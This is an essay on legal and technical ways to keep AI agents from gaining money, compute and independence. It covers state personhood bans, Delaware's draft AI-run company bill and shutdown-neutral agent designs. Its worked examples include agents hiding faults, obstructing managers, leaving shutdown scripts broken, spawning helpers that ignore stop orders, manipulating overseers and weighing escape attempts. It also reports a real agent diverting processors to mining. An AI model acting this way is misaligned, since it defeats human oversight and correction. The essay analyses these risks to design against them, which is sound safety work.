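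Denying ownership might preserve human control because an operator can switch off its own machines whenever it likes. If an AI agent owned the machines it ran on, the operator might need a legal ground and a hearing to switch them off, and the agent could keep running until the hearing was over. An agent with money could also pay for computing power after its operator stopped paying, and hire lawyers to argue against shutting it down.

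The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio makes a broader version of this argument. In The Hans India's *AI Rights Debate*, he warns that giving AI systems rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". Alexander and Simon (2026) disagree in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*. They argue that even if some future AI systems were natural persons under US law, the ordinary rules for balancing rights would permit a mandatory off-switch in almost every situation that matters for safety. The switch would have to suspend the system reversibly and store its weights and state, because permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

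Alexander and Simon's argument is a good answer to the claim that rights would make shutdown illegal. It is less reassuring about delays to shutdown, since a wealthy party can usually prolong a legal process more than a poor one can.

### State bans and their two aims

Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, and also covers bodies of water, plants and the weather. Neither state needed a separate rule on property, because something that is not a legal person cannot own anything. The inclusion of AI alongside parts of nature suggests that legislators were thinking at least as much about lawsuits on behalf of rivers as about keeping control of machines. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states that explicitly prohibited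 AI personhood as of 2026.

Legislators in Ohio and Missouri introduced more detailed bills in 2025. These would bar AI systems from owning property or holding title to it, including financial accounts and intellectual property. Anything an AI system generates or manages would belong to the people or organisations responsible for the system. The Ohio bill would also bar AI systems from serving as company directors or managers. A 2026 bill in Oklahoma would simply deny AI systems personhood.

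Such rules can serve two aims, keeping humans liable and keeping them in control, and a law can achieve one without the other. If the server agent deletes a customer's records, the company may have to pay even if the manager could not have stopped the deletion. Liability gives people a reason to keep control of an agent, but it doesn't give them a way to do so. A manager might also be able to stop an agent at any moment and yet owe nothing for the harm it does.

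The property rules in the Ohio and Missouri bills mostly serve the first aim. They specify who owns the assets that an AI system manages, which presupposes that AI systems will go on managing assets. Ohio's rule against AI managers does more to keep humans in control, because it concerns who makes the decisions.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware may go in the opposite direction. The state matters because many American companies incorporate there, including 68% of the Fortune 500 in 2022, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill from June, would create a new kind of business called an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC).

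An AI agent would manage the AIC and conduct its business. The AIC would have a single "member", roughly equivalent to a sole shareholder, which could be a human being or an ordinary Delaware company but not another AIC. Under the draft, the AIC would own the assets and the member would own the AIC, so the agent would own nothing, although some news reports describe it as owning the assets.

The server agent's company could set up an AIC to sell website hosting, become its member and appoint the agent as manager. The agent would then sign contracts and spend the AIC's money without asking anyone, though it would have to record each action. The company could still retrain the agent or alter its abilities, change the AIC's stated purpose, and withdraw surplus money. It could not run the AIC itself for long, because if the AIC lost its manager, the company would have 30 days to appoint another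 AI agent.

The funding rules are the most relevant to denying AI systems resources. The member must keep the AIC "adequately capitalized", which includes ensuring that its assets exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount that the Secretary of State sets, and that it holds at least that minimum in cash or something close to cash.

Suppose the minimum is $100,000, and the hosting AIC has assets of $180,000, including $120,000 in cash, and liabilities of $50,000. It passes both tests, since its assets exceed $150,000, the sum of the minimum and its liabilities. If the AIC then loses a lawsuit and owes a customer another $60,000, its assets would have to exceed $210,000, and the member would have to put in more than $30,000, a duty that creditors could enforce.

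The draft therefore obliges a human or a human-run company to keep an AI-managed business supplied, which is nearly the opposite of denying it resources. The member could still withhold anything above the required level, but would have to close the AIC or break the law to cut off the agent's money completely.

### The state's power to stop an AIC

AICs would exist only within a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state exempts businesses from some rules. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test could last up to 24. A committee with ten voting members, among them the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court, would decide which businesses to admit. Applicants would have to swear that they had the technical ability to terminate the agent and explain how they would stop it in an emergency. Customers would learn before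 dealing with an AIC that the test was temporary and that Delaware did not endorse it.

The Secretary of State or a designee could immediately suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved. They would need only reasonable grounds to believe that the participant had broken the law or was about to, had gone beyond its approved purpose, or had otherwise harmed the interests of Delaware or its residents. The participant could appeal to the committee, whose decision would be final.

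These are strong legal powers, and an official could use them before any harm occurred. But dissolving a company does not stop the agent from running. If it is still on a rented server with the company's passwords, someone has to shut it down and change the passwords. Under the draft, that is the participant's job, and the sworn statement helps only if it is true at that time.

WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports that state senator Stephanie Hansen worried about this after agents escaped technical sandboxes, the sealed computing environments where developers test software. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee working on the proposal, replied that technical and regulatory sandboxes differ "like a firewall and a fire code", and that nobody scraps the fire code when a fire gets through a wall. He is right that an escape is no reason to give up regulation, but a regulator who orders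 a shutdown needs the technical barriers to hold until the order takes effect.

### The dispute over liability

Most public criticism has been about money. The member would generally not be liable for the debts or actions of an adequately capitalised AIC, unless the member used it for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or let it do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its purpose.

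This shield is hard to reconcile with the duty to keep the AIC funded. If a court orders an AIC to pay $10 million that it does not have, its liabilities exceed its assets. Under a literal reading of the funding rule, the member would have to pay the difference, leaving the member with little protection. If courts read the duty more narrowly, the victims would bear most of the loss.

The draft helps victims by having courts presume that an AI agent knew whatever it could derive from its training and intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. A customer suing the hosting AIC would therefore not have to begin by proving what happened inside a neural network.

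On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chair of the US House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer. According to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), he asked for all the administration's documents on the proposal by 9 November. He worried that AICs could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless actions. Meyer pointed out that an election was five days away and said he would wait for "the political winds" to die down. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* suggested that Congress might be considering limits on what states can do about AI.

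Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, also thinks the shield would encourage businesses to use riskier models. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, denies that the aim is to shield anybody and says the state is trying to define where liability falls. Fasken reported that by the end of November 2026 the bill was awaiting the legislature's return in January 2027.

Comer's objection is about liability rather than control. Delaware could fully address it by making members liable for everything an AIC does, but that would not make the agent easier to stop. Liability still affects control, because a member with little to lose has less reason to watch the agent or spend money on a reliable way to shut it down.

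The best argument for the proposal is that AI-run companies may already be possible. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) cites an earlier essay co-written by Nay, the founder of the legal AI company Norm Ai, which argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company without a human in charge. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say a ban would probably fail, and that the activity would move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. This is a reason to register and monitor such companies, but it does not by itself justify limiting their owners' liability.

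### The A-corp and agents with something to lose

Arbel and colleagues propose an algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", that resembles the AIC, but their reasons have more to do with controlling the AI systems themselves.

The first difficulty is telling AI agents apart. In one example, a person lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of these agents used a defence contractor's network. Nobody can work out which AI made the decision, and some of the agents no longer exist.

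An A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and an action would legally count as the A-corp's only if it carried that certificate. Investigators could then trace the action to the human owners, whom the law would require to be identifiable. The AI manager could give subordinate agents limited permissions, such as authority to rent servers but not to borrow money.

Arbel and colleagues think the property inside the A-corp would also make the agents behave more consistently. A manager that gave broad permissions to an agent with different goals could lose the A-corp's money and compute, so it would have reason to choose and check its subordinates carefully. A-corps that did this badly would run out of resources, and the survivors would act like single agents with stable goals. Courts could then influence them with fines and damages.

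They use an analogy with employment to argue for punishing the agent as well as its owner. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse if the law could punish only Wal-Mart. The employee knows what he is planning and can choose not to do it, while his managers may have no way of knowing. Similarly, the owner of an AI agent may take every reasonable care and still not know what the agent is about to do.

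The size of the A-corp's assets determines how well this works. Suppose the server agent runs an A-corp and can save $2,000 by skipping a security check, but doing so creates a 10% chance of a breach that would cost $30,000 in damages. The expected cost is $3,000, so an agent that wants to preserve the A-corp's money does the check. But if the A-corp has only $10,000, it cannot lose more than that, so the expected cost of skipping the check falls to $1,000, which is less than the $2,000 saved.

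| Assets of the A-corp | Most it can lose | Expected cost of skipping the check | Does skipping pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | Yes |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 | Makes no difference |
| $50,000 | $30,000 | $3,000 | No |

Damages deter this agent only if the A-corp has more than $20,000. The less likely the agent is to get caught, the more the A-corp must own for the threat to work. Those assets also make the agent more powerful, though that may well be worth accepting to deter ordinary commercial harms. Damages do not deter an agent that expects to escape the courts altogether and so avoid paying.

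Delaware's funding rule could weaken the deterrent. In an AIC, unlike in the simple A-corp, the member may have to replace some of the money that the agent loses in court, and an agent that expects this has less reason to be careful. The member would probably respond by retraining or replacing the agent, but then the agent's behavior would depend on the member's control rather than on the fine.

A fine also deters an agent less if the agent can get compute elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues would rely partly on legal requirements at chokepoints, such as access to US markets and compute. They also cite the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who instead argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful for crime.

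Salib and Goldstein (2026), two of the A-corp's proposers, make a separate argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that rights are a way to give AI systems a reason to cooperate with people.

### The "rights monster"

Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, think that almost any rights for AI would start a slide towards human disempowerment. They reject natural personhood for current systems because these are probably not conscious, or at least not in the way that personhood requires. Their case against juristic personhood, which is the part that concerns ownership, does not depend on consciousness.

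Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, describes rights as freedom from control together with powers to act in the world, so giving them to AI means giving up control. Companies have gained many person-like rights over several centuries, including the right to spend money on influencing elections. Hoel thinks an AI that runs a company would inherit all of these rights at once, and he says this could start in Delaware in 2027.

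He expects the slide to continue because people find it much easier to see an AI as a person than to see a company as one, and because an AI can argue for its own rights. AI systems can also copy themselves, so if they had the vote they would soon outnumber human voters. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) gives some support to the first step: because law develops by analogy, the existing rights of corporations could supply a plausible argument for AI personhood.

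The voting example is weak evidence against AICs because companies cannot vote. The political spending example is stronger. A chief executive decides how to use a company's rights without personally acquiring them, and an AI manager could likewise direct a company's donations without owning any property. Delaware's draft confines an AIC to its stated purpose, which would probably rule out political spending by a hosting business, but that purpose can be anything lawful except banking.

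It is harder to judge whether one concession leads to the next. The AIC would begin as a small, temporary experiment, and Fasken says the act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. Hoel and Aguirre can reply that by then businesses would have customers and debts, and their owners would ask for an extension. That is plausible and explains how an experiment might become permanent, but it doesn't explain how an AI that manages a hosting company would end up with the rights of a human being.

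Their recommendations are more useful than the slope argument. They recommend requiring natural persons to control AI systems, registering the systems, and making the systems' decisions readable in court, so that nobody can use an AI to avoid liability. They also recommend building AI with minimal capacity for consciousness, so that people can deny it personhood without injustice. Requiring human control goes further than the bans in Idaho and Utah. Those bans deny personhood to an AI, so they don't cover an AIC, in which the legal person is the company.

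### Spending money that belongs to somebody else

The server agent has never owned anything, yet it spends up to $40,000 a month. A company with 1,000 such agents could have AI systems directing up to $40 million a month without breaking any ban on AI ownership. Legal title determines who is entitled to the money, but practical control depends on who can move it and how quickly anyone else can stop them.

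| Where the money is | Who has title under an ownership ban | Who can move it | How people could stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's account | The company | The agent, up to its cap | The manager closes the account |
| A human helper's account | The helper | The helper, on the agent's instructions | The helper refuses, or the bank freezes the account |
| A cryptocurrency wallet whose key only the agent has | A human or a company | The agent | Somebody shuts down the agent or obtains the key |

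In the first case, a ban changes almost nothing day to day. The manager could already close the account, and once the agent has paid a supplier, the company cannot get the money back just because it legally owned it.

A ban matters more over time because it prevents an agent from lawfully saving money. Suppose the server agent spends only $35,000 of its budget each month. After a year it has saved $60,000, which belongs to the company. If the agent could keep those savings, it could keep paying for machines at its full budget for a month and a half after the company dismissed it. It could also invest or lend the money, and the manager would have no right to take it back.

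The ban also makes human helpers less dependable to the agent. An agent that persuades somebody to hold $60,000 for it cannot sue if that person spends the money on a car. The agent would have to find a loyal helper, pay in small instalments, or have some other hold over the person. A persuasive agent might manage any of these, but they are riskier than opening an account, and each extra person who knows about the arrangement could report it.

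A law against AI ownership is much less effective for cryptocurrency, because whoever has the key can move the coins, regardless of who a court says owns them. The ROME agent did not need legal personhood to divert its developers' processors to mining. A ban would give the developers a clear claim to any coins, but they would still have to find the coins and get the key. Exchanges and cloud providers could make the coins harder to spend by requiring customers to be legally identifiable, but the agent could look for sellers that do not require this.

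## Designing agents that have no incentive to resist

Spending caps and ownership bans don't remove any reasons an agent has to get around them, and a tight cap can add more. To remove those reasons, some researchers look for objectives under which an agent gains nothing by steering the manager's decisions or dodging a stop order.

### Finding an incentive on a diagram

The usual tool for designing agents with no incentive to resist is the causal influence diagram, which links an agent's decision to its utility (the quantity it tries to maximise). Arrows show what affects what, and arrows into the decision show what information the agent has when it decides.

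Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, use the example of a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and who cares about the students' test results. Part of the diagram looks like this:

lecture online → attendance → test results

Putting the lecture online changes attendance, and attendance changes the results, so the lecturer may have an incentive to control attendance. Illness also changes attendance, but whether the lecture is online doesn't affect illness, so the lecturer has no incentive to use this decision to control illness, however useful healthy students would be.

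Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved the general rule. A diagram with one decision allows an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. The agent has this incentive if, under every optimal way of making its decision, there is some alternative decision *d* for which

E[U, with X as it would be after *d*] ≠ E[U]

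E[U] is the agent's expected utility. On the left-hand side, the alternative decision affects utility only by changing X.

The theorem is more useful for ruling out incentives than for finding them. If the diagram has no path, the agent does not have the incentive, whatever numbers the designer fills in. A path means that some numbers would produce the incentive, but the real ones may not, and the diagram does not show how strong it would be.

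### Clicks and opinions

Everitt and colleagues apply the rule to a system that recommends posts and tries to maximise a user's clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also work through the user's opinions:

posts → user's opinions → clicks

The system may therefore have an incentive to change the user's opinions. For example, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

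Suppose a user clicks on 30 of every 100 gardening posts and 20 of every 100 angry political posts. A month of angry posts would raise the 20 to 60. The system shows 100 posts a month for two months.

| Posts | Actual clicks | Clicks predicted for the original user |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 30 + 30 = 60 | 30 + 30 = 60 |
| Angry politics | 20 + 60 = 80 | 20 + 20 = 40 |

If designers reward a recommender system for actual clicks, it will favor angry posts. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Changing the user's opinions then has no effect on the system's score. The system still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it keeps showing things the user likes.

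The prediction has to be about the user as they originally were. If the company retrains the prediction model every month on the latest clicks, the angry posts change the user's opinions, which change the training data and so the model's predictions. Everitt and colleagues say the company could avoid this by training the model to predict the clicks that each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

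A system with no incentive to change its users can still change them. For example, a user who already likes angry posts will be shown plenty of them and may well become angrier.

### Path-specific objectives

Rewarding predicted clicks is one case of a more general method, the path-specific objective. An agent with such an objective ranks its actions by their effects along some causal paths and ignores their effects along others. In the example, the designer calculates that the angry posts would get 40 clicks rather than 80 if the user's opinions stayed the same.

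For the server agent, one path that a designer might want to block is

agent's reports → manager's decision to stop it → time it keeps running → speed of the website

The designer could score each possible report as if the manager's decision were fixed. The agent would then gain nothing by swaying the manager with a flattering report, but it would still gain by reporting a broken machine if somebody then repairs it.

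This is hard to do because the designer has to know which variable to hold fixed, what value to give it, and how the agent's actions affect everything else. If the agent could also keep running as a copy on another provider's machines, fixing the manager's decision would leave that path open. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the designer must know the causal relationships and that diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time. They add that many of the relationships follow directly from design choices. Design choices do determine how clicks enter a score, but they determine much less of how a manager reacts to a worrying forecast.

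The theorem also describes an agent that really does maximise the utility on the diagram, and training does not guarantee that.

### Making a stop order cost nothing

Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, deals specifically with shutdown. The designer adds a correction term to the agent's utility function so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not someone orders it to shut down.

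Suppose the server agent expects 90 points if it runs to the end of the month without a stop order. If the manager does order it to stop, it gets 10 points for shutting down and 0 for carrying on. The chance of a stop order is 20%, but the agent can cut this to 5% by hiding a fault from the manager. Without a correction, its expected utilities are

- honest: 0.80 × 90 + 0.20 × 10 = 74
- hiding the fault: 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 10 = 86

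so it hides the fault. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give the correction as

E[normal utility, if no stop order comes] − E[shutdown utility, if one does]

which is 90 − 10 = 80 here. The agent receives these 80 points whenever the manager orders a stop. Shutting down now brings 10 + 80 = 90, the same as an uninterrupted month, so both lines above come to 90. If hiding the fault takes any effort at all, the agent does better not to bother. It also still prefers to shut down once the order has come, because carrying on would bring only 0 + 80 = 80.

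The weakness appears when the stop button fails. Suppose the button runs a script that shuts the agent down, the script has broken, and the agent would lose 1 point of website speed by repairing it.

| | Repair the script | Leave it broken |
|---|---|---|
| Utility if no stop order comes | 89 | 90 |
| Utility after a stop order, uncorrected | 10 | 0 |
| Correction | 79 | 90 |
| Utility after a stop order, corrected | 89 | 90 |

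The agent leaves the script broken because the correction fully makes up for whatever it loses by being unable to shut down, so it can plan as if no stop order will ever come. Thornley, Roman and colleagues also raise this objection in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). Carey and Everitt add that such an agent might create helper agents that ignore stop orders, because it doesn't prepare to receive one itself.

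A later variant called causal indifference fixes this fault. The agent adds up how well it would do if no stop order came and how well it would do if one did, ignoring any influence it has over whether one comes. Repairing the script gives 89 + 10 = 99 and leaving it broken gives 90 + 0 = 90, so the agent repairs it. The designer has to make shutting down valuable enough, because if it were worth half a point instead of 10, repairing the script would give only 89.5 and the agent would leave it broken. In diagram terms, this is a path-specific objective that blocks the path from the agent's earlier decisions to the stop order.

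Neither version gives the agent a reason to keep the manager informed. If the server agent discovers that the website is leaking customers' addresses, it gains nothing by either hiding or mentioning the leak. A manager who doesn't know about the leak has no reason to order a stop.

### Agents that don't mind how long they run

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) takes a different approach, based on "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is one whole run of the agent, up to its shutdown. Preferences here describe behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

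A server agent of this kind would always choose a month with a fast website over a month with a slow one, and two months with a fast website over two months with a slow one. It would choose at random between running for one month and running for two, even if the website would be slow in the one-month run and fast throughout the two-month run.

Thornley's agent has no preference between one fast month and two fast months, or between one slow month and two fast months. No single scale of points can describe these preferences. If one fast month and two fast months were both worth 90 points, the agent would prefer two fast months to a slow month worth 60. The design is deliberate, because several theorems showing that agents will often have incentives to cause or prevent their own shutdown assume agents that can rank every pair of outcomes.

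Thornley and colleagues argue that choosing at random between different run lengths would not lead an agent to resist shutdown half the time, because agents in the real world rarely get to choose how long they will run. They choose actions that change the probabilities of different lengths. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, an agent with POST preferences will be neutral about those probabilities, meaning it will never give up anything it values to make one length more likely than another.

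Suppose the server agent can obstruct the manager, which takes a little effort but makes a two-month run more likely:

| | Score if it runs for one month | Score if it runs for two | Chance of two months | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the manager alone | 80 | 160 | 50% | 120 |
| Obstruct the manager | 79 | 158 | 90% | 150.1 |

An agent that maximises its expected score obstructs the manager, but a neutral agent leaves the manager alone because obstruction scores lower in both cases (79 rather than 80, and 158 rather than 160).

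Thorstad likens a neutral agent's reasoning to the bad argument that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you would rather have kept the money. The argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent makes the same mistake by ignoring how its actions affect its chances of running for longer, but it is designed to do so.

### Training agents to be neutral

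To produce such agents, Thornley and colleagues use a reward function called DReST, short for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent plays the same short game over and over, and its reward for collecting a coin of value *c* is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here *m* is the total value of the coins the agent could have collected in a run of that length, so a longer run is not worth more just because it offers more coins. *i* is the number of the current round, *k* is the number of different lengths the game allows, and N is the number of times the agent has already chosen the present length. Because λ is between 0 and 1, the agent gets less reward for a length the more often it has chosen it.

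For example, take λ = 0.9 and two possible run lengths, and suppose the agent chose the long run in rounds one and two. In round three, another long run multiplies its reward by 0.9^(2 − 1) = 0.9, while a short run multiplies it by 0.9^(0 − 1), or about 1.11. The agent can't tell which round it is in, so it can't alternate between long and short runs. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible within that length.

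Thornley and colleagues first tried this on very simple agents moving around small grids. In one grid, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. The ideal agent presses the button half the time, collecting a coin worth 2 on short runs and a coin worth 3 on long runs. The agents learned to be both neutral and effective, and did not need many more rounds of training than ordinary agents.

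*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to neural networks and small language models. The researchers measured neutrality on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing evenly between two. On grids they had not seen in training, the networks scored about 0.75 with one learning algorithm and 0.77 with another. The networks also collected 11% and 18% more, respectively, of the coins available for their chosen length than ordinary agents did. This surprised the researchers, who suspect that choosing randomly kept the networks from memorising the training grids.

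The two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered multiple-choice questions. In training, each question offered a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run, with no uncertainty about the length. The harder test used 500 questions in which a model could pay to make a longer run more likely, much as in the server agent's table above. *Towards shutdownable agents* gives these results:

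| Model | Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | Questions on which this was the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 62% | 59.4% |
| Qwen, after | 30% | 0.6% |
| Llama, before training | 42% | 53.0% |
| Llama, after | 23% | 0% |

The models had trained only on choices between definite lengths, so this is some evidence for Thornley's prediction that POST leads to neutrality. But a fully neutral model would score 0% in both columns. If Qwen picked its answers according to these probabilities, it would still accept a loss to influence its shutdown on about three questions in ten. An operator could avoid most of this by having the model always give its likeliest answer. In an earlier version, which stated outright that the model could influence a human overseer, training a smaller Llama model reduced the rate from 91% to 47%. However, answering questions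 about imaginary scores is very different from managing servers with real passwords.

### What a neutral agent may still take

In another test, which is more relevant to denying resources, the trained Qwen model favoured influencing shutdown when doing so also improved the score for *every* length of run. This is consistent with neutrality, which only stops an agent from giving up score to get a longer run.

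Extra machines make the website faster whether the server agent runs for one month or two, so a neutral agent has as much reason as any other to open a second account with another provider. Even if the machines in that account also make the agent harder to stop, neutrality gives it no reason not to open the account. This design could remove one motive for breaking a limit on resources, but it does not replace the limit.

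A reply in the online discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents* similarly concedes that a neutral agent would create helper agents if they improved its results for each length of run. The reply adds that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and that an agent unwilling to accept a loss to get a longer run would not accept one to hide its helpers from people for that purpose. This is moderately reassuring about copies, but less so about cases where the agent hires a different model.

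Thorstad mainly objects that neutral agents lose performance. In his example, a grid run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, and the longer run yields more coins. A neutral agent still chooses between them at random, however large the difference. If the short run offered 1 coin and the long run 1,000, it would average about 500, while an ordinary agent would collect 1,000 every time. Both would get the maximum score on the researchers' measure of usefulness, which compares an agent only with the best possible run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, and plan to test it.

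How much an agent's neutrality about its running time matters in practice depends on who decides that time. Suppose the server agent's password expires every week unless the manager renews it. A neutral agent would not spend any time reminding the manager if the only benefit was a longer run, but the manager could set a calendar reminder. Neutrality would be a bigger problem in a robot that has to find its own way back to a charger, if a flat battery counts as shutdown.

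Thorstad thinks designers should establish how likely agents are to resist shutdown before accepting such a drawback, and he considers the existing evidence weak. The case for accepting it is that neutrality is meant as a failsafe. An agent might learn the wrong goals and pursue them in every run, yet still let people stop it. This helps only if neutrality is easier to instil than good goals. Thornley expects it is, because trainers can observe exactly how long a run lasted but often can't tell whether the agent behaved well. This reason seems sensible, but nobody has yet tested it against the alternatives.

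### Training on short-term results

A simpler way to make an agent indifferent to its future is to reward only what happens soon. Suppose the server agent could spend an hour writing a misleading case for a bigger budget, which would lose it 2 points of website speed during that hour but gain it 1 point in each of the next 100 hours. The request is worth +98 if training credits the agent with the whole total, but −2 if training scores each hour separately, with no credit for later hours. In a diagram of the second setup, no path leads from the manager's decision about next week's budget to the agent's utility.

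An agent that considers only the next hour's reward would still have an incentive to resist a stop order due in the next ten minutes. It would also be worse at its job. If a new machine takes an hour to start, renting one before a surge in traffic brings only costs within that hour, so the agent would have no incentive to do it. Thornley and colleagues raise the same difficulty about giving an agent goals that expire after a set time, since there may be no period that is both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe.

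In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a compromise called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA. Training still does not reward an action for its later results, but an overseer adds a score for how good they expect the action to be in the long run. The server agent can therefore learn to rent machines early if the overseer understands why. If a misleading budget request brings benefits a week later, the training algorithm does not receive that result, so it cannot strengthen the habit.

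This restriction also reduces performance. Suppose renting machines in some odd pattern would save $3,000 a month for reasons nobody understands. An agent trained in the ordinary way could discover the pattern from its results. An agent trained with MONA would miss it unless the overseer happened to approve of the steps, so its long-term planning can be only about as good as the overseer's foresight. The protection also depends on the overseer's judgment, since an overseer who is fooled by a well-written budget request will approve it on the spot.

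### Why this is not yet obedience

An agent with no reason to resist a stop order may still have no reason to follow one. It may also leave the manager unable to tell when to give one. Carey and Everitt therefore define a stronger property, "shutdown instructability", which has three conditions:

- Obedience: if the human orders a stop, for whatever reason, the agent shuts down.
- Vigilance: the agent makes sure that the human orders a stop whenever, on the information the human has, stopping would be better than continuing.
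- Caution: people can stop the agent without ending up worse off than some neutral starting point, which counts as zero.

Together, vigilance, obedience and caution guarantee that the human does not lose out on average. If continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human orders a stop and an obedient agent complies. The human therefore always does at least as well as they would by stopping the agent, and caution means that stopping it has an average value of at least zero for the human.

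To see what each condition contributes, suppose the server agent's plan for the month has a 70% chance of gaining the company 20 and a 30% chance of losing it 100. The manager normally finds out which outcome to expect early enough to stop the plan.

| Situation | Average result for the company |
|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 = 14 |
| The agent ignores the order | 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16 |
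| The manager hears nothing and lets it run | 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16 |
| Stopping the agent costs the company 60 | 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 60 = −4 |

The company loses the same amount whether the agent disobeys or the manager is ignorant. A manager who knows nothing could stop the agent every month as a precaution, but would then get 0, making the agent useless. The last row covers an agent that has made itself hard to do without. If stopping it cost 120 rather than 60, even a well-informed manager would let the bad plan go ahead, so the agent would not need to disobey.

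Indifference methods do not guarantee all of this. Carey and Everitt's proof that causal indifference leads to shutdown instructability relies on the assumption, among others, that an agent with no interest in influencing the shutdown order will keep the human vigilant. The server agent that does not mention leaked addresses violates that assumption. A neutral agent seems to have the same problem.

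Another approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, gives the agent a reason to listen to people, because it is unsure what they want and treats their behaviour as evidence about it. Thorstad uses this idea to argue against the claim that shutdown is a hard problem. He argues that a request to stop is a credible sign that something is badly wrong, so an agent that cares about people's preferences should change its mind. He compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat what it has found in the street but drops it when told to.

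Whether the agent changes its mind depends on what it believed beforehand. Suppose the server agent thinks there is a 1% chance that its plan is harmful. It expects the manager to order a stop in 90% of harmful cases and, by mistake, in 5% of harmless ones. After a stop order, the chance of harm rises to

0.01 × 0.9 ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

With a gain of 20 and a loss of 100 as before, continuing is still worth about +1.5, so the agent ignores the order. If it had started at 2%, the chance would have risen to about 27%, continuing would have been worth about −12, and the agent would have stopped. Carey and Everitt mention this problem of inaccurate starting beliefs and add that such agents may also disregard people who are not fully rational.

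Thorstad can reply that he is concerned with catastrophes. If the possible loss were 10,000 instead of 100, the agent would stop even if it started at 1%. This holds for an agent that counts the catastrophe as a loss and thinks it possible. But orders to stop are most needed when an agent is wrong about whether the catastrophe would be a loss or whether it is possible.

An agent could satisfy all three conditions of shutdown instructability and still get past a resource limit by manipulating people. Carey and Everitt point out that an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more compute. A vigilant human would have no reason to stop it, because it does good on balance.

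Carey and Everitt describe an algorithm that guarantees the property by having the agent pursue its task only in ways that satisfy the three conditions. But vigilance and caution both depend on what is good for the human. A designer who could specify that accurately could have the agent pursue it directly, and a mistake in the specification would remove the protection when it was needed. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations that don't require a complete account of human values, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, or penalising actions with large or irreversible effects. However, they expect some existing methods not to achieve full vigilance.

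Obedience is the one condition that does not depend on values, but it requires a definition of "shut down". Switching off the machine is enough for a simple program but could be dangerous for a system that runs an electricity network. A server agent that has passed its work to helpers at other companies could switch itself off when the manager asks, while the helpers carry on.

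## How denial changes an AI's reasons to cooperate

An operator may have to run a capable agent without knowing whether it would rather escape. A misaligned agent can cooperate or try to escape the operator's control. Denying it resources can make escape harder, but it can also make cooperation less rewarding. Whether denial gives the agent more reason to cooperate depends on which effect is larger.

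### When an escape attempt pays

Suppose the server agent secretly wants to run as many copies of itself as possible. It values cooperating at C, a successful escape at T, and a failed attempt, after which the manager shuts it down, at F. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt has an expected value of *p*T + (1 − *p*)F. This is more than C when

*p* > (C − F)/(T − F)

The condition rearranges one that Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) use in *Safety Cases* to judge whether the risk of getting caught would deter an AI. They compare the ways of deterring an AI to ways of preventing crime: making honest life more appealing, making crimes harder to get away with, punishing criminals more severely, or leaving less to steal.

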